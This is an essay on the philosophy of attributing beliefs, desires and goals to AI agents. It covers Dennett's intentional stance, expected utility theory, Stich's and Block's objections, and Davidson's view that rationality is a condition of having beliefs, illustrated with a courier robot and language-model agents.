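# Attributing goals to AI agents: the intentional stance and the limits of rationality principles

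## Beliefs, goals and rational action in the explanation of machines

To attribute a goal to an agent is to explain or predict what it does by naming something it is trying to bring about. People routinely do this with each other, with dogs, with chess programs and, increasingly, with artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A goal rarely explains much without a claim about what the agent believes, and the two together predict behaviour only if the agent acts more or less rationally. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson built theories of mind around this kind of explanation in the second half of the twentieth century. Dennett called the method of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires the intentional stance. Researchers who study AI systems have since adopted this method, and they face the same philosophical problems.

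### A courier robot at a closed door

A courier robot in an office building sets off down a corridor with a parcel, passes two offices, and stops at a closed door. Opening doors uses battery charge, but the robot opens the door and goes in.

Most people would say the robot stopped there because it wants to deliver the parcel and believes the recipient is inside. This is a decent explanation because it also accounts for the two offices the robot ignored and the charge it used, and it helps us guess what the robot will do next. For example, if somebody in the corridor tells it that the recipient has gone home, it will probably turn round.

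But the robot's want and belief are not enough to explain why it stops at the door. A second robot could have the same want and belief, never connect them, and roll on to the end of the corridor. A third could reliably do whatever it believes will frustrate its wants. Neither would stop at the door, so the explanation of the first robot must also include the premise that it acts sensibly on what it wants and believes. We leave this premise out in conversation because we can usually take it for granted with people.

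The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives one common version of the premise: if someone believes that an action would lead to some event, desires that event, and has no overriding desire against it, this will typically cause an intention to act. This version describes what usually happens. It becomes a rationality principle when we restate it as a rule about what an agent with given beliefs and goals *ought* to think or do, and then use that rule to predict what the agent will think or do. The observer in the corridor who assumes that the robot largely follows such principles is making a rationality assumption.

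The clause about overriding desires leaves out details needed to predict what the robot will do. If the battery is nearly flat, the robot may have better reason to head for its charger than to open the door. The observer therefore has to specify how much the delivery matters compared with getting stranded, and how sure the robot is that anyone is in the office.

### What beliefs, desires and goals are

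In philosophy, a belief is the attitude of taking something to be the case. It need not involve reflection or doubt. For example, most people believe that they have a head but rarely think about it. Belief is a propositional attitude, which is a mental state directed at a proposition, the sort of thing a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition, as in "the robot believes that the recipient is inside". The robot can want the door to be open while believing that it is closed, without contradiction, because wanting and believing are different attitudes. The robot is mistaken if it believes that the recipient is inside when the office is empty, but wanting a closed door to be open is not a mistake and instead gives it a reason to act.

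Desire is harder to define, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out several competing theories. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Because the definition refers to belief, it excludes mere tics. Someone who stutters has a tendency to stutter but no desire to, and a robot that drifts left because of a bad wheel does not want to go left. But the definition is still too broad. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, gets nervous, and serves that way as a result. He is disposed to do what he believes will make him double-fault, but he does not want to double-fault.

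These definitions depend on each other. A person who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep rain off. If she liked getting wet, the same belief would produce different behaviour. So no single belief or desire determines behaviour on its own. Robert Stalnaker, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025), accepts this circularity and defines the two together. To desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true along with one's other beliefs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) takes a similar approach, in which a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever has to be true for those actions to promote them.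 Opening the door promotes delivery only if the recipient is behind it, so we attribute to the robot the belief that she is.

Saying that an agent has a goal claims less than saying it has a desire. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent's behaviour is organised to bring about, in this case the recipient having the parcel. A desire is an attitude towards such a state of affairs, and on some theories having one requires more than behaviour.

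### Expected utility

The usual way to make "acts sensibly" precise is expected utility theory. A utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by how probable it is if the agent performs the act:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the act × utility of the outcome)

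According to expected utility theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Theorists often interpret these probabilities as the agent's degrees of belief, so the recommended choice depends on how confident the agent is about each outcome and how much it cares about it.

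The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* works through an example in which someone about to take a long walk thinks the chance of rain is 0.6.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

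Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the walker's probability of rain falls to 0.4 and nothing else changes, leaving it has an expected utility of 6 and taking it still has 5, so a change in belief changes which act is better. A change in preferences can do the same, even if the walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order. If the chance of rain stays at 0.6 but being wet counts for 2, being encumbered for 4 and being free and dry for 8, leaving the umbrella is better by 4.4 to 4.

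So we need to know the relative sizes of the gaps between an agent's utilities, as well as the order in which it ranks outcomes. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because doubling every utility or adding seven to each does not change which action is rational. Knowing only that the courier robot prefers delivering the parcel to saving battery is not enough to predict what it will do when it is unsure who is behind the door.

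### Policies and language-model agents

A policy is a rule that gives the action an agent takes in each situation, or the chance of each action if the rule is probabilistic. The robot has a policy even if no engineer has written it out as a list, and the policy contains no reference to wants or beliefs. Anyone who knew the whole policy could predict the robot's behavior without talking about goals.

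An observer in the corridor who watches one delivery sees what the robot does in a handful of situations and has to guess what it would do in others. "It wants to deliver the parcel" is a compact way to make that guess, which is much of the description's appeal.

Many of the AI systems to which people now attribute goals are language-model agents. A language model is a neural network that produces text in response to text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer runs it in a loop with a task and some tools. The program gives the model the task, and the model writes a next step, such as a web search or a command to edit a file. The program carries out the step, adds the result to the text and gives the model the full text again. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops the loop.

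Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, an early and well-documented simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant had a written backstory with an occupation, relationships and goals. The program recorded each inhabitant's observations in a "memory stream", used a language model to score memories for importance and draw general conclusions from them, and then had the model write a plan for the day. One inhabitant's goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party. She invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and included their answers in her plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that little connects these conversations apart from the goal of a party.

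The goal here is written in a file in plain English, but we still have to infer whether the agent is pursuing it. The written goal matters only because the surrounding program feeds it to the model when the model plans, and because the resulting behaviour tends towards a party. An agent could have one goal written in its instructions and behave as if it were pursuing another.

The courier robot could itself be a language-model agent, with a camera for input and wheels and a door-opener among its tools. According to Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, the word "belief" originally applies to situations where someone engages with the world, finds something out and adjusts what they do. A plain chatbot cannot do this, for example by going to check whether a particular pot is full of water and then reporting back. In his view, less caution is needed with the word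 as developers add capabilities, up to systems that see through a robot's camera and control its movements. A robot that opens a door, finds an empty room and goes to look elsewhere is fairly far along that progression.

### Whether an attribution is useful, whether it is true, and whether the system is conscious

Arguments about whether machines "really" want things tend to mix up three questions.

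One question is whether it is useful to attribute goals and beliefs to the system. It clearly is for the robot, at least for anyone who has to guess which door it will stop at next. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, make the same case for language models with an example in which a model uses the new name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. Supposing that the model intends the two names to be equivalent explains the text it produced and predicts how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. It would be much harder to make the same predictions from an account of the network's implementation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) grants that treating language models this way is often helpful in practice, but warns that their beliefs are far less stable than those of people or animals. Changes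 in the surrounding text easily modify them, and a model will readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An attribution that predicts well in one conversation may therefore fail in the next.

Philosophers also disagree about whether these attributions are true. Some think all talk of belief, about humans as well as machines, is useful but false, like saying that the sun is going down. Others hold that beliefs are real in the way the equator is real. The equator is not a physical line on the ground, but it can still be true that a country lies on it. Representationalists require more than a pattern in behaviour. On their view, the robot believes that the recipient is inside only if something within it represents her as inside and plays the right role in its processing.

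Interpretationists hold that the right pattern of behaviour is enough for having beliefs and desires, and on their view the usefulness and truth of such attributions nearly coincide. Lederman and Mahowald put the view roughly as follows: a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. This makes rationality part of the definition of belief, rather than only an assumption observers use to explain behaviour. List (2025), who is broadly sympathetic to Dennett, worries in *Can AI systems have free will?* that this makes agency seem to depend largely on the observer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini review the main theories and conclude that almost all of them suggest that agents like those in Smallville can have beliefs and desires. On theories based only on behaviour, however, this conclusion depends on how such agents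 would act across a wide range of circumstances, and one well-organised party is weak evidence of that.

Whether the robot has conscious experiences, and whether a failed delivery bothers it, are further questions. A few theories tie desire or belief to consciousness. On the pleasure-based theory, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming so, and a robot that feels nothing would then desire nothing. Eric Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to conscious experience in his account of belief, which would make an unconscious machine with the right behaviour a borderline believer at best. These are minority views. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue against them that if an advanced alien species made contact, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues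 (2025) also treat consciousness separately in *Deflating Deflationism*. They think that people's ordinary practice of attributing beliefs and desires to language models gives those attributions some support, which further evidence could overturn, and they urge more caution about consciousness.

This discussion covers whether attributions of belief and desire to machines are useful and true, but not whether machines are conscious. Readers who think desire requires feeling can read "desire" as "goal".

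### The missing premise

The usefulness and the truth of these explanations both depend on an unstated premise, that the robot will do what is rational. An observer who relies on this premise needs some idea of what is rational, and expected utility theory supplies only part of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the normative theory of choice a "minimal account of rationality" because it leaves aside which preferences are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable in the situation. For example, it doesn't specify what the robot should conclude from a light under the door. The encyclopedia's entry on the theory's rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, probabilities too imprecise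 to express as a single number, and aversion to risk. Some philosophers deny that anyone could write down a full set of principles of rationality. Even if someone did, a person or robot with limited time and memory might not be able to use them in full. People nevertheless predict one another and their machines tolerably well while these questions remain in dispute.

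## The intentional stance: predicting a system by assuming that it is rational

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. He describes three strategies the player could use, which he calls stances. They differ in what the player has to know and in what can make the prediction go wrong.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

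From the physical stance, we predict what a system will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, a player could predict the computer's move by tracing the currents through it. Nobody could do this in practice, so people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns with an obvious cause, such as an unplugged computer.

From the design stance, we ignore the physical details and assume that the system will do what it was designed to do. A player with a copy of the chess program could work out the computer's move by following the instructions one by one. Most people use this stance on an alarm clock. They can tell from the dial when it will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. But Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that this won't work for a clock full of liquid helium, and we would have to use physics instead.

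From the intentional stance, the player works out the best move and expects the computer to make it. Dennett thought this was a human's best hope against the strongest programs of 1971, which were already too complex for their designers to predict from the code. The player now assumes that the machine is well designed as well as working properly. If the program overlooked knight attacks, the prediction could fail even if every part of the machine worked.

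The player has to ask which move would be most rational given the computer's goals, constraints and information. The goals might be checkmate, winning pieces and defence, each with some weight, and the constraints are the rules and the position. The information includes where the pieces are and may include facts about the opponent. If the computer has information that its opponent can't see four moves ahead and is too fond of exchanging knights and bishops, its best move might be a trap that would be a poor choice against a master.

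These predictions can easily be wrong. The player may not know what information the computer has, several moves may be equally good, or the player may be worse at chess than the machine. Finding the best move would also usually take far more computation than anyone can do. But the stance still narrows the possibilities. Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit.

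People can switch stances as it suits them. Someone waiting for a parcel would do best to treat the courier robot as an agent that wants to deliver it. An engineer rewriting the robot's navigation code would use the design stance, and a technician looking at a burnt-out motor would use the physical stance.

### Working out what a system believes and wants

Both players in a chess game can see the board and know what counts as winning. An observer in an office corridor has less to go on. The procedure in *True Believers* is meant for cases like this:

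1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do.

Dennett gives rules for the middle steps. We credit a system with all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. Someone who has spent an hour in a room knows who else is there, but probably not the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, because she has no reason to care. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually relies on true beliefs. For example, she may believe something false because she correctly believes that Jones told her so and that Jones is pretty clever. For desires, we start with basic ones such as survival, food and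 comfort, and add desires for whatever the system believes will serve them. We assume perfect rationality at first and revise it downward when we have to.

The courier robot's camera has passed the nameplates on several doors, and nameplates matter for deliveries, so we credit it with knowing who works in those offices. We have no reason to credit it with beliefs about the carpet. It has no biological needs, so we infer its desires from its job, which is to deliver parcels without running out of charge. If somebody tells it that the recipient has moved to the third floor, we expect it to head for the lift, even if that person is lying, as long as the robot has no way to tell.

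Datteri (2026) points out in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that the assumption of rationality connects beliefs and desires to action and also helps the observer choose which beliefs and desires to attribute. His example is a robotic vacuum cleaner that turns towards the kitchen when its battery light comes on. To explain this, an observer assumes that turning was rational and looks for beliefs and desires that would make it so. Perhaps the cleaner wants to recharge and believes that its docking station is in the kitchen. An observer who wants to predict what the cleaner will do has no behaviour to work back from yet, so she has to ask what it ought to believe and want.

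We choose which beliefs and goals to attribute to a system partly by assuming that it is rational, so one failed prediction can rarely refute that assumption. Dennett notes that when people surprise us, we first suppose that they hadn't heard, hadn't seen, or wanted something else, and question their rationality much later. In Datteri's example, if the vacuum cleaner turns away from the kitchen, we can still call it rational by supposing that it believes there is a more powerful docking station in the dining room. This flexibility is a weakness if the observer only explains behavior after it happens. It is less of a problem if she has to make further predictions, because a cleaner with that belief should go to the dining room and try to dock.

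### What the stance predicts without a definition of rationality

In 1971, Dennett used "rationality" to mean only optimal design relative to a set of goals and constraints. He later declined to define it. Datteri quotes him as saying, "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say." Dennett did say that it is neither logical consistency nor deductive closure (believing everything that follows from what one believes). This is in tension with the procedure from *True Believers*, which starts from an agent who believes all the implications of its beliefs and no contradictory pairs. Perhaps the best way to reconcile them is to treat closure and consistency as a first approximation that the observer then corrects.

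Datteri thinks the missing definition means the stance cannot give precise predictions. Dennett never connects the stance to decision theory. Even if he had, an observer would still need to know which actions the system is choosing between and how it predicts and values their consequences. Two people could take the intentional stance towards the same robot and expect different behaviour. If the courier robot's battery were nearly flat, one might expect it to try the door and the other might expect it to go and charge.

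But the stance works well in the many cases where any sensible account of rationality gives the same answer. Dennett gives the example of a mouse that can see two holes, one guarded by a cat and the other with cheese beside it. Anyone can predict, without knowing anything about mouse brains, that it will head for the cheese. He would also bet good money that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five.

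He also uses the stance against behaviourism, particularly B. F. Skinner's attempt to predict behaviour from stimuli and responses without mentioning beliefs or desires. Suppose a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food, and we move the bar an inch further away. If the mouse has learned only a series of movements, it should take four steps and jab its nose into the air. If it wants food and believes that pressing the bar will produce some, it should take a fifth step.

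A behaviourist could reply that the mouse has learned to produce an effect, the bar going down, by whatever movements work. Dennett answers with the example of a man who has learned to press the button under the longer of two pictures. We then show him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. If he has learned to pick the picture that is actually longer, the illusion shouldn't fool him, but if he acts on what he believes, he will pick the one that looks longer. Dennett presents these as thought experiments rather than results, but I doubt many behaviourists would have predicted a different outcome.

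The intentional stance doesn't explain why a system is rational. Dennett compares intentional language in a scientific theory to a loan. A psychologist who claims that one part of the brain sends a message to another has assumed that something can read the message, and she still has to explain how. She repays the loan by finding a mechanism, which means moving to the design stance. Similarly, "It knew this was her office" may be enough for the person waiting for the parcel, but it won't help an engineer build a robot that can read nameplates.

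### People who reason badly

People often reason badly but still have beliefs. The philosopher Stephen Stich thinks this is a devastating problem for Dennett (*Dennett on Intentional Systems*, 2011, first published in 1981).

A well-known example of bad reasoning comes from the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. A subject sees four cards showing, say, E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter asks which cards the subject must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people leave out the 7, and many choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back. Stich reports that people do far better when the cards are replaced with envelopes and the rule is that a sealed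 envelope has a 5d stamp on it, although the logic is the same.

It seems natural to say that these people understood the instructions, wanted to get the answer right, and made a mistake. Stich argues that we couldn't say this if only perfectly rational agents had beliefs. We also couldn't say that an astronaut set his controls wrongly because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window, or that a man with a severe chocolate allergy really wants the chocolate bar at the checkout. Psychologists who study errors in human reasoning would have to give up their subject, because their hypotheses are about people with inconsistent beliefs.

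Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work, a "hard line" and a "soft line", and complains that Dennett never clearly chooses between them. On the hard line, we keep the ideal of perfect rationality and accept that talk of belief breaks down when people fall short of it. If a man contradicts himself, Dennett writes, we can either insist that he doesn't mean what he says or take his word and credit him with an irrational set of beliefs. Dennett thinks neither option is stable.

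Dennett argues against building room for error into the definition of belief, which he compares to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with no more than *k* illegal moves is still a legal game. Poor players who make an average of three illegal moves per game without noticing are playing chess badly, not playing a different game that allows three illegal moves. Similarly, somebody who won't accept a consequence of his own beliefs can't defend himself by citing a rule that excuses him from it. Dennett advises anyone who wants to predict the errors themselves to stop talking about beliefs and use the design or physical stance.

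Stich replies that people don't do this. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change, he assumes the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that the boy believes quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Stich is still treating the boy as having beliefs, and his explanation is useful because it suggests that the boy will get other sums wrong too.

Some failures do make us hesitate. Stich compares two factory workers. Oscar, an engineer, had data that logically implied an explosion was likely, but nobody could have known this until a professor proved a new theorem six months later. We don't think Oscar was irrational. Otto's job was to order an evacuation if a red light flashed, and he failed to do so. He can't excuse himself by saying he remembered the instruction and saw the light but it never occurred to him to order one. We would suspect he was asleep or had a sinister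 motive. Stich concludes that we compare other people with ourselves rather than with an ideal. We accept mistakes we could imagine making and struggle to make sense of the others.

On the soft line, we start with the ideal and then adjust for particular weaknesses, such as poor memory or bad arithmetic. In a later passage that Stich quotes, Dennett grants that people learn a lot from experience about how others behave, but insists that this knowledge rests on a normative framework. Stich prefers this to the hard line, but he doubts that such a framework exists. He asks whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory of vortices, and whether a frog ought to believe that an insect is flying off to its right or only that there is some food there. He thinks we don't really know what these questions mean, and that logic and decision theory won't answer them.

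Dennett also appeals to evolution, arguing that natural selection should produce creatures whose beliefs are mostly true and whose behaviour is mostly appropriate. Stich answers that selection favours useful beliefs, which can be false. An animal that gets ill from one food and then avoids every similar food will hold many false beliefs, but it may live longer as a result.

I think Stich is right about how we treat each other, and the soft line concedes much of his point. But his alternative is harder to apply to machines. By his own account, we have no comfortable way to say what a subject believes if its pattern of inference is very different from ours. A courier robot might plan perfect routes and still repeatedly drive into glass doors. An observer who asks what she would do in its place won't be able to predict much of its behavior.

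### The lectern, the thermostat and the lookup table

The intentional stance may also let us attribute beliefs and desires to too many things. Dennett gives the example of a lectern. We could suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. If it is rational, it will stay put, and it does. Dennett rules out the lectern because this explanation tells us nothing new. We already knew that it wouldn't move, and we picked the beliefs and desires to fit.

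The computer scientist John McCarthy defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He ascribed three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat, that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and the goal that the room be OK. McCarthy knew that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs or goals to it, but he thought simple machines were useful for clarifying what such ascriptions mean. He thought the ascriptions would be most useful for systems whose structure we know very little about.

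Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat has beliefs, but he points out that it has no concept of heat. If we connected the same control unit to different equipment, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most it believes that some A is too F. He then imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job without rebuilding it. Eventually we can't think of any other setting in which it would work, and at that point Dennett says that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in.

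We have more reason to attribute beliefs to the courier robot than to the thermostat, because the robot's map of the building and its ability to understand that someone has gone home would be useless for controlling a water tank.

The philosopher Ned Block's lookup-table machine is a harder case. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length, such as an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would seem to converse intelligently, and we could predict it very well from the intentional stance, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster.

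A defender of Dennett can reply that nobody could build this machine. Suppose the courier robot worked from a table, and its sensors could distinguish only ten situations each second. The table would need 10^60 entries to cover every possible history of the first minute. After 80 seconds it would need 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real robot that copes with this many situations has to use the same components in many of them, for example by consulting one map for every delivery. So if the intentional stance works well on a real and versatile system, this is good evidence that the system isn't a lookup table.

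I don't think this fully answers Block. He only needs the machine to be conceivable. If it could behave exactly like a believer without believing anything, there is more to belief than predictable behaviour. Anyone who thinks that predictable behaviour is all there is to belief has to accept that the machine would have beliefs.

### Real patterns and the dispute over instrumentalism

Instrumentalism about beliefs is the view that they are useful devices for predicting behaviour and needn't correspond to anything inside the system. Dennett often sounded like an instrumentalist. Stich quotes him describing beliefs and desires as "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action. Dennett also imagined two robots that act just like a woman called Mary, one by closely copying her internal processes and the other by a quite different method. He thought we should ascribe Mary's beliefs to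 both. Fodor and Lepore quote a 1987 passage in which he sketches an emerging consensus that strictly speaking there are no beliefs or desires, although talk of them is "practically indispensable".

But in *True Believers* he calls belief a "perfectly objective phenomenon". He imagines Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict everything we do from the motions of particles. They can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors. Dennett argues that they could still miss something real. The broker could have placed the order with countless other movements, with almost the same effect on the market. The Martians won't see what these movements have in common unless they see them all as ways of ordering shares.

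Dennett developed this idea in "Real Patterns" (1991). Roughly, a pattern is real if it lets us describe some data more briefly than by listing every bit. For example, suppose a row of 1,000 dots alternates between black and white, except for ten errors. Listing every dot takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule and listing where the errors are, at about ten bits each, takes a little over 100 bits. The pattern is therefore real even though it is imperfect. If the dots were random, we would expect no description to be much shorter than the full list.

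Dennett illustrated this with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. These rules produce a "glider", a group of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who recognises a glider can predict that it will be ten cells away after 40 steps, as long as it doesn't hit anything, without working out any individual cells. It is possible to build a computer in the Game of Life, including one that plays chess. Dennett pointed out that we could then predict the behaviour of an enormous number of cells by working out the best chess move.

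In *True Believers*, Dennett describes his view as a "milder sort of realism", not as instrumentalism. We choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. On Dennett's view, when somebody's beliefs seem to contradict each other, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. For example, if the boy sold a 12-cent lemonade for a quarter and gave 11 cents change, there might be no fact about whether he believed that 25 minus 12 is 11 or that he was handing over 13 cents.

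Stich isn't satisfied with this, because he thinks moral responsibility depends on what goes on inside people. Dennett had admitted that it would be unsettling to discover that some "people" were organic puppets controlled remotely by Martians. Stich asks why, since we could still predict the puppets just as well from the intentional stance. If the discovery would make us deny that they have beliefs, then our ordinary concept of belief isn't only about predictable patterns. This seems to me a good argument about the ordinary concept, but it doesn't show that the patterns are unreal. An observer needs only those patterns to guess which door the courier robot will stop at.

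### Whether people treat robots as rational

Many researchers have tried to find out whether people take the intentional stance towards robots. Datteri argues that their methods test whether people attribute mental states to a robot, but not whether people expect the robot to act rationally on those states, which the stance also involves.

Datteri regards the InStance test, which Marchesi and colleagues introduced in 2019, as perhaps the most advanced questionnaire of this kind. It has 34 scenarios, each with three photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub. In one, iCub leans towards its opponent's cards while the opponent looks away. Participants move a slider between two descriptions, that iCub was trying to cheat and that it was unbalanced for a moment. The researchers convert the answers to a scale from 0 to 100 and average them. A high score suggests that someone sees a mind in iCub,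 but Datteri points out that it doesn't show how they think iCub's mental states lead to its behaviour. A participant could think that iCub wants to cheat but will try to do so in a completely senseless way.

This matters when people decide what to do around a machine. In Datteri's example, a pedestrian may think that an autonomous car wants to avoid hurting her but doubt that it will act rationally on this desire. If so, she will probably wait for it to pass.

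She might also predict the car without thinking about rationality. Datteri suggests that people could use simple regularities, such as "if the robot wants to recharge and believes that the docking station is in room X, it will turn towards room X". This links a desire and a belief to an action, and someone could use it without knowing that turning towards room X was rational. Such a regularity can also supply the premise that was missing from the explanation of the courier robot. However, the observer needs a regularity for each kind of situation, whereas the assumption of rationality can give her predictions for situations she has never seen. Datteri thinks laypeople may well see robots in this more mechanical way, but he leaves the question to future experiments.

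People can also assume that a system is rational without attributing mental states to it. Datteri's example is rational analysis, a method the psychologist John Anderson set out in 1991. The researcher specifies the system's goals, models the environment it has adapted to, and makes minimal assumptions about its computational limits. She then works out the optimal behaviour, compares it with the evidence, and revises the theory if necessary. For example, she might suppose that the goal of human memory is to retrieve information from the past that a person needs. She doesn't have to suppose that memory wants anything, or that anyone's brain performs the calculations she used to find the optimum.

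Datteri describes a 1995 experiment in which Gergely and colleagues tested whether 12-month-old infants expect rational behaviour. One group repeatedly saw a ball take a curved path around an obstacle to reach its destination. The other group saw it take the same path when the obstacle was behind it, so the detour was pointless. Both groups then saw the ball make the trip with no obstacle, sometimes along a straight path and sometimes along the curved one. The infants who had seen the ball avoid an obstacle were more surprised by the curved path than by the straight one, even though they had only seen the ball take the curved path before.

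Gergely and colleagues took this as evidence that infants can adopt the intentional stance by the end of their first year. The infants seem to have expected the ball to reach its goal in a sensible way. It is less clear that they thought the ball had beliefs, since nothing they saw depended on what it believed. Datteri asks whether researchers could adapt this experiment to robots. The original experiment works because it defines rationality precisely and very narrowly, as taking the shortest path that avoids obstacles. That definition would be enough to test whether people expect a courier robot to take a sensible route to a door, but researchers would need a broader definition to test whether people expect it to choose sensibly between the door and its charger.

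## Rationality as a condition of having beliefs and goals

An observer who takes the intentional stance assumes that the courier robot is rational and then checks her predictions. If they keep failing, she can drop the assumption and read the robot's code instead. Davidson (2004) held in *Problems of Rationality* that a system must be largely rational to have any beliefs or desires at all. On his view, an observer who drops the assumption must also stop attributing beliefs and goals to the robot. It also follows from his view that nobody can first establish what a system believes and then check whether it is, on the whole, rational.

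This thesis is called constitutive rationality. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, calls the general position normativism and contrasts it with the more modest idea that we have learned from experience that people are mostly rational. Gibson also counts Dennett as a normativist, and Dennett's "hard line" on contradictory beliefs comes close to that position. But Dennett credited a thermostat with beliefs and a chess computer with goals, whereas Davidson thought that even "the computer plays chess" was a metaphor.

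### Why one belief needs many others

The argument starts from holism, the view that an attitude gets its content from its relations to other attitudes. Somebody who thinks that a piece of ice is melting must have a good many true beliefs about ice, such as that it is cold, solid and has something to do with water. Otherwise we would have no reason to say that the thought was about ice. In Davidson's example, we can learn from a computer that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. He denies that the computer knows this, because it has no idea what flights and Tuesdays are or where Turin is. A programmer could add those facts, but understanding each one would require others. Desires also depend on other attitudes. To want to win at chess, a player has to understand what winning is, and the desire has to compete with other things the player wants.

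The next premise is that the relations that give an attitude its content are largely rational. If a woman believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu, she should believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If we are sure she believes this and she then seems to say that Tahiti is to the west, we have probably misunderstood her. Davidson's point is that a belief without this connection wouldn't be the belief that Tahiti is east of Honolulu. He doesn't base this on any finding that people seldom contradict themselves. Connections with action, such as the one between expecting rain and picking up an umbrella, also help give attitudes their content.

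A system whose states had none of these connections would therefore have no beliefs or desires. Suppose the courier robot's memory contains the entry "recipient in 214", but the robot searches the other offices, offers the parcel to anyone it meets, and stores "recipient not in building" next to the first entry with no effect on what it does. The engineer who chose the label no doubt intended it to mean that the recipient is in 214, but it would be very odd to say that the robot believes this.

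Someone could object that the entry gets its content from whatever causes it, so perhaps it is enough that the robot's camera produces "recipient in 214" when and only when the recipient is in 214. Davidson agrees that causes matter, and that the presence of dogs should normally make us believe that dogs are present. But he points out that the causal link depends on other beliefs. A man who doesn't know that dogs bark may hear one barking on a dark night and not come to believe that a dog is there. This seems right for human beliefs about dogs, but it is less convincing for a simple detector, which may respond to one thing in one way whatever else is in its memory. A defender of holism has to say that such a detector has no beliefs, and many objections to Davidson start from this implication.

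### The principle of charity

Davidson also argues from what an interpreter has to do. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe the problem as a circle. We need to know what a speaker believes to find out what her sentence means, and vice versa. We escape the circle by holding one fixed while we study the other.

Suppose an unfamiliar courier robot plays a high tone outside some offices and a low tone outside others. When it plays the high tone, the office is occupied nine times out of ten. We would naturally take the high tone to mean "somebody is in" and say the robot is wrong one time in ten. But the record fits "nobody is in" just as well, if the robot is wrong nine times in ten. It also fits a robot that knows who is in and wants to mislead us. Once we allow a system to be mostly wrong, or to reason mostly backwards, there is no limit to how many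 interpretations fit its behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* calls this the problem of "too many possible interpretations".

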